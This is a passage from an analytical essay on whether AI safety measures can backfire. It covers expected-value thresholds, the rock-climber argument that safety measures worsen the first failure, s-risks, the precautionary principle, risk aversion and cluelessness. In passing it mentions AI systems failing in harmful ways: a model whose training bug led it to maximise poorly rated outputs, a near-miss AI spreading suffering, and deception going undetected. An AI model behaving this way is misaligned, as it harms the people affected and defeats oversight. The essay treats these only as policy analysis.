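| 70% | none | 29% | 1%, 50 times as large | −0.09 | none |
| 69% | 1%, 50 times as large | 29% | 1%, 50 times as large | 0.4 | 2.5% |

The result therefore depends on the difference between the two extremes. In the last row, raising the chance of the large harm from 1 to 1.2 percent raises the threshold to 3.3 percent, and raising it to 2 percent removes the threshold. An analyst can thus reject almost any measure by considering only extreme harms, or approve almost any by considering only extreme successes.

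### Whether both tails are heavy

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, make up a large share of the total. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive altruism*, argue that attempts to do good have a heavy tail on both sides. Their argument has three steps:

1. The best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, and account for a substantial part of all the good done. Much of the appeal of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, depends on this claim.
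2. The arguments that effective altruists give for this claim also support a heavy tail of harm.
3. Some counterproductive interventions therefore do orders of magnitude more harm than ineffective or moderately harmful ones, and anyone who ranks causes or assesses interventions should take this into account.

The first step is plausible for AI work but has little supporting evidence. The researchers in Clatterbuck's account gave estimates that differed by a factor of 100, but that could reflect disagreement about a typical project more than differences between projects. A better reason to accept it is that a handful of companies and governments control the most advanced systems. A measure that changes what all of them do affects most of the risk, but most measures don't change what any of them do.

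That reason applies equally to harm, which supports the second step. For example, a treaty that binds every leading developer could end a dangerous race, but it could also give the lead to whichever country cheats.

Funders turn down proposals that look dangerous, so severe harms should be rarer than equally large benefits. If screening halved the chance of the harm 30 times as large, and ordinary harm occurred in those cases instead, the programme's threshold would be 3.9 percent instead of 9 percent. But reviewers are better at spotting a dangerous experiment than at predicting how rivals will respond to a law, and the largest harms may well come from such responses.

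Another reply is that some large successes have no matching failure. A reliable test for deception in AI models might do enormous good, while developers could discard a test that clearly failed. Severe harm would come from a test that failed without anyone noticing. An analyst should therefore look for a way severe harm could happen before adding it to the calculation to match a large success.

The third step describes a population of interventions, but an analyst usually has to judge a single one. If 1 percent of AI policies do severe harm, then 1 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for a policy the analyst knows nothing else about. It is too high for a training course for safety inspectors, which can hardly affect the whole industry, and may be too low for a treaty.

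### Safety measures that postpone failure

A more specific argument for severe backfire concerns when AI systems fail. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up would kill her, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

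The three philosophers think AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument, which Cappelen and colleagues published in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
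- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, because these precautions don't make scalpels or burglars more dangerous.

The break-even formula cannot represent this kind of backfire while the loss, L, stays fixed. Suppose a measure removes a fraction e of the probability of failure but makes a failure worse by a fraction g. The expected net benefit is then

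pL[1 − (1 − e)(1 + g)] − C

When e and g are both small, the term in square brackets is close to e − g. The $10 billion programme has an assumed efficacy of 0.1 percent, so if it also made a catastrophe 0.05 percent worse, its threshold would double to 2 percent. If it made a catastrophe just over 0.1 percent worse, it would have no threshold. If failure is certain whatever anyone does, as it is for the climber, e is zero and no benefit offsets an increase in severity.

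A larger example shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose AI passes through three stages of power, and a failure costs $1 trillion at the first, $30 trillion at the second and $1,000 trillion at the third. Without a safety measure, the chance of failure is 50 percent at each stage, except in the first row of the table below, where failure at the last stage is certain. The measure lowers the chance to 30 percent at the first two stages. The table gives expected losses in trillions of dollars.

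| After an early failure | Last stage with the measure | Loss without the measure | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development stops | Failure still certain | 258 | 497 |
| Development stops | 30% chance of failure | 133 | 154 |
| Development stops | 20% chance of failure | 133 | 105 |
| Development continues | 30% chance of failure | 516 | 309 |

In the second row, the measure makes AI safer at every stage but still raises the expected loss, because development more often reaches the stage where a failure is worst. The measure would reduce the expected loss only if it brought the chance of failure at the last stage below about 26 percent. But if development continues after an early failure, the same measure reduces the expected loss by 40 percent. Cappelen and colleagues' argument therefore depends heavily on whether small failures prevent large ones.

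### Whether small failures prevent large ones

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a limited disaster would slow the race to build human-level AI. In its model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so learning that disasters are worse than expected doesn't change the advantage of being first. A developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's would even speed up. A limited disaster slows the race only if it is bad enough that regulators change the incentives, for example by making developers liable for damage.

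Anthropic's short pauses after the 2026 testing incidents loosely fit this account. But no one died in those incidents, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to 10,000 deaths.

Some dangers may also give no early warning. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), compares them to the danger in a banking system whose members gradually reduce their cash reserves. While reserves are adequate, a bank in trouble can borrow from the others, so its difficulties don't lead to stricter rules. Once reserves fall far enough, the same shock can bring down the system. If AI weakens institutions in this way, withholding safety measures would not produce a small accident that serves as a warning.

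Someone can think accidents lead to better policy without wanting more of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend campaigning for a ban on dangerous AI development after an accident, but they say their proposal does not support causing accidents. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who relaxed safety rules in the hope of an accident would be using the victims merely as a means. The regulator would also need an accident severe enough to bring about a ban but not to end humanity, and nobody can control an accident's severity that precisely.

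### Replies to the climbing argument

Cappelen and colleagues consider three groups of replies, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that danger may occasionally exceed safety even if the two are usually balanced. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but it could take a long time. If the annual chance of failure stayed at 10 percent, a failure within 50 years would be almost certain. If it started at 10 percent and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be only 19 percent. Even if fallible safeguards kept the annual chance from falling below 0.1 percent, humanity would have an even chance of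 avoiding failure for almost 700 years if the risk stayed at that level.

Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but say that the total harm matters more. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly but reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the later attacks are certain and unaffected by the first. They reply that with AI, an early disaster might prevent a later one, and apparent safety might attract funding that brings the final disaster forward. Both effects are possible, but an analyst would have to estimate them. The example also shows that the severity of the first failure is a poor substitute for the total loss.

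Other holists point to the benefits of AI before a disaster, or to what people learn from a serious failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider the benefits too speculative to rely on. They also argue that if safety measures make one climb worse, repeating the climb makes the outcome worse each time. This argument assumes that the climber learns nothing important from a fall, which is what these holists dispute.

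Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure occurs. Cappelen and colleagues worry that it might also delay failures or make their timing more variable. Variable timing matters because the damage grows quickly. If it doubles every year, a failure in year five does 16 times as much damage as one in year one. If the failure is equally likely to come in year three or year seven, the average date is still year five, but the average damage is 34 times the year-one figure. Still, they concede that some mitigation would be worthwhile. In their analogy, handles fixed to a cliff might let a climber get higher before she falls, but she could grab one on the way down.

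Readers of a forum post about Cappelen and colleagues' argument raised two further objections. The first is that the argument assumes its conclusion. The conclusion does follow almost at once from the premises, but spelling them out lets supporters of a safety measure see what they have to deny. The second, more serious objection is that the main measure many safety advocates want is a pause, which would keep AI systems from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. The argument therefore counts mainly against measures that let developers build more powerful systems sooner, and how strongly it counts against those measures depends on whether safety problems are delaying such systems.

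It also depends on the damage not having reached its maximum. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues point out that a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall cannot make the fall any worse by climbing higher. The same would be true of AI systems that could already cause human extinction, unless something worse than extinction is possible.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some researchers think there could be a worse outcome, suffering on a cosmic scale, for instance if future civilisations created vast numbers of digital minds that could suffer. They call these risks "s-risks". Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, considers the worst of these outcomes much less likely than human extinction, but a small probability can still matter if the loss is large enough.

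At a baseline risk of 5 percent and a net factor of 0.4, the $10 billion programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points. Suppose it also changes the probability of an outcome 100 times as bad by 1 in 5 million, which is too little for any survey or experiment to detect. An increase of that size would cancel the programme's whole benefit, and a decrease would double it.

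The main route to such a backfire is a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values. An AI that cares only about making paperclips has no particular interest in minds, whereas one that cares about minds but has a slightly wrong idea of happiness might fill the universe with miserable minds. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless precedent in which OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximise them.

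An essay on the website Reducing Suffering suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research advances. With no research, the AI's goals are unrelated to human values, and with perfect research there is no miss. More research therefore raises the risk only if we have not yet reached the peak. The essay also gives a rough calculation for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, an AI could add far more suffering than it could prevent. A chance greater than one in a million of an AI maximising suffering by mistake would then outweigh the gain from teaching AI to minimise it. The author calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether near misses are the most dangerous case.

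Better alignment could also prevent suffering. DiGiovanni points out that an uncontrolled AI might run computations that suffer, or cause suffering by fighting other AIs, and that alignment would make both less likely. But alignment could also help a cruel ruler control AI, and DiGiovanni concludes that it is unlikely to robustly reduce s-risks. One participant in the online discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* expects alignment research to reduce them on balance, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026) describes how an AI aligned with today's values could make our neglect of suffering permanent, even without a technical error.

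Outcomes worse than extinction belong in the calculation, but they can change the result in either direction. An analyst should include them when a measure could cause them by a specific route, as work on giving AI human values could, and should also include the ways the same measure could prevent them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a group that works to reduce s-risks, plans to analyse how its own interventions could backfire and to watch for developments that would show it was safe to go ahead.

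### When the harmful tail is longer, and what limits it

When the baseline risk of catastrophe is low, a programme can raise it by far more than it can reduce it. At a baseline of 5 percent, the largest possible benefit from the $10 billion programme is 1,000 times that of an ordinary success, while the largest possible harm is 19,000 times the size of that ordinary benefit. A 1 in 47,500 chance of making catastrophe certain would cancel the programme's expected benefit. Unless the baseline is very high, the fact that probability cannot exceed 100 percent is therefore not enough to rule out rare, severe harms deciding the result.

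It also places no limit on severity. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the distribution of rare catastrophes tends to have a heavy tail because we know so little about them. Under some assumptions, this makes the expected loss infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the result holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and society's risk aversion. A break-even calculation with a finite maximum loss avoids infinities, but the analyst then has to justify the maximum, because the answer may depend on it.

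The chance to stop the programme early is often a more useful limit. Suppose the severe harm, 30 times as large as an ordinary success, builds up evenly over ten years, and officials have a 50 percent chance of noticing the problem and ending the programme after two. The average severe harm is then 18 times an ordinary success, and the threshold falls from 9 to 4.3 percent. The officials would have to watch for a visible sign of the harm, such as a reckless rival taking the lead.

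This limit doesn't apply to irreversible measures. Researchers cannot withdraw a published technique the way a legislature can repeal a reporting rule, and a government that has gained control of all advanced AI may not give it up. For these measures, the analyst should count the severe harm at its full size. Inaction can also be irreversible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that AI becomes harder to remove as it spreads through the economy, so a decision to wait could make a later ban impossible.

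### Precaution on both sides

Avoiding any measure that might cause severe harm resembles the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental agreements. Hardly anyone objects to the weak form of the principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) criticises the strong form, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

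He objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. His example is a US proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, so precaution seems to require the new one. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending that much makes people poorer, and poorer people are less healthy. On the most pessimistic estimate he cites, the expense could cause as many as 30 deaths. Higher water bills might also drive people to private wells with more arsenic in them, so precaution forbids the new limit as well as the old one.

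The same happens with AI. Strong precaution forbids building very powerful systems because they might kill everyone, forbids a partial pause because a reckless rival might take the lead, and also forbids leaving things as they are. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues for "wide viewscreens" that take in the risks on every side.

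Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that officials neglect distant dangers and need prompting to consider them, and Sunstein grants that this is sometimes true. They can also argue that one risk is far greater than the others. They may be right, but showing this requires estimating each risk and making the comparison that the principle was supposed to replace. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

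Vredenburgh raises a different difficulty, that the verdict depends on how many decisions the principle covers at once. Suppose the principle forbids anything that adds at least one percentage point to the risk of extinction. If 100 successive AI systems each add 0.05 points, the principle permits every one of them, although together they add about 5 points. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that the assessment of each decision should also include the later development it makes more likely, and that the accumulated risk will eventually cross the limit anyway. They agree that politicians might not act when it does.

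A funder who ignores every chance of severe backfire below 1 in 1,000 could approve 100 safety measures that together have an almost 10 percent chance of causing at least one. Including small probabilities in the average is safer than dropping those below a cutoff.

### Reporting how much depends on the extremes

An analyst can show readers how much extreme outcomes affect the result by reporting the threshold without them, with severe harm alone, and with both severe harm and severe help. For the $10 billion programme, with extremes 50 times as large as ordinary effects and a 1 percent chance of each, the threshold is 2.5 percent without extremes. There is no threshold with severe harm alone, and it is 2.5 percent again when severe help is also included.

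The analyst should also report the probability of severe harm at which the decision changes. Let F be the net factor without extremes, m the size of the severe harm relative to an ordinary success, and p₀ the threshold without backfire. If the severe harm takes the place of some ordinary harm of size 1, the decision changes when its probability reaches

(F − p₀/p) / (m − 1)

For someone who puts the baseline risk at 5 percent, p₀/p is 0.2, so the programme is worth its cost only if the net factor stays above 0.2. The table gives the probability of severe harm at which the net factor falls to 0.2.

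| Size of the extreme effects | No chance of large help | 1% chance of equally large help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 30 times | 0.69% | 1.69% |
| 100 times | 0.20% | 1.20% |
| 1,000 times | 0.02% | 1.02% |

These figures are easier to discuss than a general warning about rare, severe harms. If experts who have considered the routes to severe harm put its probability well below the figure in the table, the decision does not change. If their estimates fall on both sides of that figure, the decision depends on how likely severe harm is, and the analyst should say so. Experts who estimate only the average size of harmful effects tend to picture a typical failure, so the organiser should ask separately for the probability of a harm at least 30 times as large as an ordinary success, and of an equally large benefit.

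In the right-hand column, the harm can be 2.2 percentage points more likely than the help if the extremes are 10 times as large, but only 0.02 points more likely if they are 1,000 times as large. In the second case, the analyst would need to know whether the chance of severe harm is 1.01 or 1.03 percent, and no expert can distinguish between those probabilities.

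## Choosing how much aversion to causing harm to build in

The thresholds so far all rest on expected value, which treats a certain benefit and a gamble with the same average benefit as equally good. Many people disagree, and a funder might reject a measure that lowers the risk of catastrophe on average because it has a 30 percent chance of raising that risk. An analyst can include this reluctance in the calculation, but first has to ask what the funder is averse to. Depending on the answer, the threshold can rise, fall or disappear.

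### Three kinds of aversion

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report by Laura Duffy, distinguishes three attitudes:

- Aversion to bad states of the world puts extra weight on the worst ways things could turn out, whatever causes them.
- Difference-making risk aversion puts extra weight on the chance that one's own action does nothing or does harm.
- Ambiguity aversion calls for extra caution where the probabilities themselves are poorly known.

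Suppose a city is considering a flood barrier that it will probably never need. Someone averse to bad states of the world would want to build it. Someone with difference-making risk aversion might prefer to spend the money on school meals, because the barrier will probably make no difference. Someone averse to ambiguity would ask whether the flood forecast is based on a century of records or on a guess.

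### Buchak's rule

In standard theory, the only reason to prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100 is that the second $50 is worth less to you than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that wanting to be sure of getting something can be another reason. Her character Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he still prefers the guaranteed $50. Buchak thinks this is rational, because people can reasonably differ in how willing they are to risk a worse outcome for the chance of a better one.

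Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, values a gamble with two outcomes as

worse outcome + w(P) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here P is the probability of the better outcome, and the risk function w converts that probability into a weight. If w(P) equals P, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person gives the better outcome a weight smaller than its probability, such as the probability squared. For someone who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally, the coin flip is worth a quarter of $100, or $25.

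A free measure with a 70 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 30 percent chance of doing one unit of harm has an expected value of 0.4. Squaring 0.7 gives 0.49, so its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.49 × 2, or −0.02, and the cautious person refuses it. Squaring amounts to valuing the gamble at the average of the worse of two independent tries, because both tries succeed only 49 percent of the time.

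If the harm is as large as the help (r = 1), squaring lowers the highest acceptable backfire probability (π) from 50 to 29 percent. If the harm is twice as large as the help, squaring lowers the limit from 33 to 18 percent.

Buchak's main evidence that expected utility theory leaves something out is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. But most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. These two choices can't both maximise expected utility, however someone values the three sums. Someone who squares probabilities can make both choices if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to them as $1 million.

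Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that the standard theory can be made to accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. That dispute is about how to describe cautious people, but an analyst working for a cautious person still needs to know how cautious they are and what they are cautious about.

### Why aversion to catastrophe does not penalise backfire

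The calculation for the free measure applied Buchak's rule to the difference the measure makes. Someone averse to bad states of the world would instead apply the rule to how the world turns out, and would reach a different conclusion.

Suppose the world either suffers a catastrophe or doesn't, and the baseline risk is 5 percent. A free measure has a 70 percent chance of lowering the risk to 4 percent and a 30 percent chance of raising it to 6 percent. The overall probability of catastrophe with the measure is 4.6 percent, so the measure raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 95 percent to 95.4 percent. Anyone whose risk function rises with probability prefers the higher chance, however cautious they are. The possibility of backfire affects their choice only by changing the overall probability of catastrophe, as it does for someone who is neutral about risk.

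If the measure costs money, this kind of aversion makes it more attractive. Squaring the probabilities turns the improvement from 95 to 95.4 percent into one from 90.25 to 91.01 percent, which is nearly twice as large, so a person who squares them will pay nearly twice as much for the measure.

Aversion to bad states can penalise backfire if a backfire could lead to something worse than the catastrophe, such as suffering on a cosmic scale. But the penalty may be small. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, squaring weights a rare worst-case outcome at about 2 times its probability and the catastrophes that the measure prevents at about 1.9 times theirs, so only close decisions would change. A stronger penalty requires difference-making risk aversion or ambiguity aversion.

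The table gives the threshold for the $10 billion programme under each attitude, with π = 0.3 and r = 1. Someone with "slight" aversion would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3 percent chance of saving 1,000. In the ambiguity row, the analyst knows only that π lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and puts three-quarters of the weight on the worse figure.

| Attitude | Break-even probability |
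|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.5% |
| Averse to bad states of the world (squaring) | 1.3% |
| Averse to ambiguity | 3.3% |
| Averse to raising the risk oneself (slight) | 4% |
| Averse to raising the risk oneself (squaring) | none |

### Changing the risk and changing the outcome

In the last two rows, the programme gets credit for lowering the probability of catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. A stricter donor might give credit only if the programme prevents one. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, the programme changes the outcome in about 1 in 20,000 possible histories.

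A neutral person can ignore this, since the chance of no effect drops out of the net factor. It matters a lot to a cautious person, because squaring a chance of 1 in 20,000 gives a weight of 1 in 400 million. The next table shows the highest backfire probability that different people would accept if the programme were free and r were 1, assuming each person raises probabilities to a fixed power.

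| Chance of saving 1,000 people needed to give up a certain 10 | Highest π if changes in risk count | Highest π if only changed outcomes count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (neutral) | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 41% | 3% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 10% (squaring) | 29% | 0.0025% |

Someone who requires a 3 percent chance is not unusually cautious, but would reject the programme if π were 4 percent and we counted only the outcomes it changes.

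### Duffy's results

Duffy's models of difference-making risk aversion differ in the same way. Two of them count only changed outcomes. One adapts Buchak's rule by ranking the possible differences from worst to best and giving extra weight to the worst. The other gives harms extra weight in proportion to their size.

A third model measures a project's effect as a change in risk. Since nobody knows how large that change is, Duffy generates many estimates of the project's expected effect and combines them, giving extra weight to the lowest. This is ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes. It penalises a project because it might raise the risk, but not because there would probably have been no catastrophe without it.

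Duffy applied these models, and a model of aversion to bad states of the world, to the twelve hypothetical projects in the Rethink Priorities study. The table shows five of the projects, with malaria nets for comparison. The figures are risk-weighted units of benefit per $1,000, converted from rounded logarithms. They are best compared within a column.

| Scenario | π | Outcomes, weighted by rank | Outcomes, weighted by size of harm | Risk, mild ambiguity aversion | Risk, stronger ambiguity aversion | Bad states of the world |
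|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | −8 | −8 | 4 | −13 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 45% | −16 | −6 | 63 | 25 | 13 |
| 4 | 10% | 2 | 32 | 160 | 130 | 25 |
| 8 | 45% | −130 | −100 | 320 | 160 | 63 |
| 7 | 10% | −16 | 100 | 790 | 630 | 130 |
| Malaria nets | | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 20 |

When only changed outcomes count, slight aversion to causing harm makes every project with a 45 percent backfire probability worse than doing nothing. Duffy concludes that projects with a 10 percent backfire probability can withstand small to moderate aversion. This is true when the weights depend on the size of the harm, but under the rank-based model, scenario 7, which has a 10 percent backfire probability, is negative even at the low level of aversion shown here.

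The projects do much better when the calculation includes changes in risk. Scenarios 3 and 8 stay positive even under the stronger ambiguity aversion. Scenario 1 does not, because it combines a high backfire probability with only a 20 percent chance of having any effect. In these results, a project can stay positive with either weakness, but usually not with both.

All twelve projects remain positive under aversion to bad states of the world, which fits the argument about two outcomes. But when Duffy adds the stronger ambiguity aversion to that model, scenario 1 and the three others with the same two weaknesses turn negative.

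Difference-making risk aversion also counts against projects that are harmless but likely to fail. Rethink Priorities compared malaria nets with a campaign for road safety laws that had about a 24 percent chance of success. The two had roughly equal expected value, but low to moderate aversion cut the campaign's relative value by at least half.

### Whether the difference should be one's own

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. In one of their examples, a coin flip determines how much good each option does, as follows.

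| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A adds 10 units of good whichever way a fair coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails. Someone who weights each gain by the square of its probability prefers A whenever x is less than 20. But suppose x is 15, and the world already contains 10 units of good if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Then A leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20 units, while B leaves it with an even chance of 10 or 35. Nobody who cared only about how the world turns out would choose A.

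The problem is worse when several people act. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal probability, and if both choose it, exactly one will succeed. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. Someone who squares probabilities values the risky project at one life, so both would choose the safe one even if the harm reduced its net benefit to 1.1 lives. Together they would save the equivalent of 2.2 lives, when they could have saved four for certain.

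Funders of AI safety could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose 100 of them each had a free measure with a 70 percent chance of helping and a 30 percent chance of doing equal harm. If they all squared probabilities, they would all refuse. If they all went ahead, they could expect 70 successes and 30 backfires. The chance of more backfires than successes would be less than 1 in 10,000 if the results were independent, but higher if the measures could all backfire for the same reason.

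Ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes can also lead a group to a worse outcome. Suppose two people bet on opposite colours, and each can draw from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls or from one with an unknown mixture. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10.5 with the unknown one. If both use the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so both should use the unknown urn. But if each thinks the chance of winning with the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 percent, and puts more than 62 percent of the weight on the lower figure, both will choose the known one. Greaves and colleagues do not find that ambiguity aversion leads a person acting alone to choose an option like A in the coin example, so their case against it is weaker.

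They suspect that many people with these preferences want their own lives to be meaningful. They doubt this makes sense for someone who hopes to find meaning in benevolence, though they do not say it is always wrong.

Hayley Clatterbuck offers a qualified defence in an essay for Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team (WIT). One practical argument is that people usually know more about the difference they will make than about the total value of the world, so avoiding harm locally may be a sensible way to do good overall. Clatterbuck thinks this approach probably fails fairly often, and that anyone who tries it should watch for cases like the coin flip.

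She also argues that making a difference matters in itself. We judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely by luck, which suggests that what our actions cause matters. People other than the one acting can also have this concern. If a philanthropist moved millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to helping farmed insects that had a 1 percent chance of being sentient, other people could reasonably object that the money would almost certainly achieve nothing.

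These arguments give some reason to care about the harm one causes. They are less persuasive as a reason to reject a measure that makes everyone safer on average, because keeping the funder's conscience clear does not help the people at risk.

### The bias toward doing nothing

*Better difference-making views* objects that this kind of aversion depends on which option counts as the default. Suppose two options each have a 50 percent chance of causing a tornado, but in different circumstances. Someone with difference-making risk aversion will stick with whichever is the default, because switching might cause a tornado that would not otherwise have happened. Nearly every action has unpredictable side effects of this kind, so this aversion can lead to general inaction.

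A government that squared probabilities would refuse to adopt the free measure with 70 to 30 odds, because the measure's value is −0.02. But if an earlier government had already adopted it, repeal would have a 30 percent chance of helping and a 70 percent chance of doing harm. Repeal's value is −0.82, so the government would keep the measure. Its policy would therefore depend on whether its predecessor had adopted the measure.

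Aversion to causing harm can even discourage someone from persuading others to be careful. If another funder's risky project might do enormous good, talking that funder out of it might prevent that good, which counts as a possible harm done by the person who objected.

One proposed repair is to give less than proportional weight to very large effects in both directions. The 70 to 30 measure would then pass, because equal gains and losses count equally. But this also reduces the weight of severe harms. With the arctangent function, the post's example, a harm 50 times as large as an ordinary success counts only about twice as much. A measure with a 70 percent chance of ordinary help, a 29 percent chance of ordinary harm and a 1 percent chance of that severe harm would pass easily, although it raises the risk on average.

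Another fix is to compare each option with a random choice among all the available options, so that inaction gets no special treatment. But proposing a third policy could then change how the first two rank, even if nobody wanted to adopt the third.

### Donors, laboratories and governments

Small donors have the least reason to add a penalty for backfire. If many of them refuse risky but worthwhile projects, the collective loss can be large. Clatterbuck also points out that people should be less averse to risk when the stakes are small compared with everything else, as a millionaire should be about a $10 bet. Small donors should therefore usually go by the expected change in risk. Those who also want to be confident of having helped can give part of their money to malaria nets, without treating that wish as evidence against the AI project. A funder large enough to shape a whole field has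 more reason to add a penalty, because no one else's successes would offset its mistakes.

The case for extra aversion to causing harm is stronger for an AI laboratory, which exposes people to risks they have not agreed to, often estimates its own backfire probability, and may profit from work it calls safety research. A penalty for causing harm would partly correct for optimism in the laboratory's estimates. It should apply to changes in risk, because almost no safety work would pass if the penalty applied only to changes in outcomes.

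The laboratory also has to choose the right default against which to measure harm. If it takes training ever more powerful models as the default, it will penalise a pause that might backfire while ignoring the danger from the training, and so use its aversion to causing harm to justify continuing the training. It should compare both the training and the safety measure with a future in which it does neither.

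A government is responsible for the risks it permits as well as those it creates, and a catastrophe is just as bad for its citizens if it results from inaction. Aversion to bad states of the world therefore suits it best. Ambiguity aversion can also be reasonable, but only if officials apply it to every option, since the risk of doing nothing is poorly known too. Officials may also worry that a visible backfire would make the public distrust later safety rules. That loss of trust would matter, but an analyst can include it in the expected effect without adding a separate aversion to causing harm.

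Officials who disagree about the right attitude can calculate the threshold under each one. Rethink Priorities intends to use several decision theories in its modelling for similar reasons. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, the $10 billion programme passes under every attitude in the table of thresholds except the strongest aversion to raising the risk oneself, so the officials would only need to decide whether to be that cautious.

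## Acting when the direction of the effect cannot be estimated

Each threshold so far has needed a single value for the backfire probability (π), however cautious the officials are. For some measures, there may be no good reason to choose one value over another, even after a thorough search for ways they could backfire. Philosophers call this cluelessness: having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total effects are better or worse than the alternative's. Some kinds of cluelessness don't change the threshold, but others can mean that no threshold exists.

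### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers someone helping an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. If any of those people conceive a child that day, the delay will probably change which child it is, and so everything that child goes on to do. These effects are unlikely to actually cancel out, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to move further from zero as their number grows. The good deed is therefore about as likely as not to make history worse.

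The unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady across the road cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and thinks it shouldn't stop us from acting on the effects we can foresee.

AI measures also have effects like this, since any large programme changes who meets whom and who takes which job. These effects make harm more likely without changing the average effect, so they don't change the threshold, just as a wider normal distribution doesn't.

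In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to think that an act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments don't mirror each other, so we can't assume they cancel.

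A pause by some AI developers has the same structure. It could allow more time for safety research, but it could also let a less careful rival take the lead, and each effect needs separate evidence. Complex cluelessness can change the break-even threshold because it puts the average effect in doubt.

Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases relies on a version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that our evidence does not distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If all you know is that someone will take a book with a one-colour cover from a shelf, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes the chance of red one half, or into all the colours, which makes it much smaller. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because even the statistics of medical trials depend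 on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails, which would make cluelessness a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

### A range of backfire probabilities

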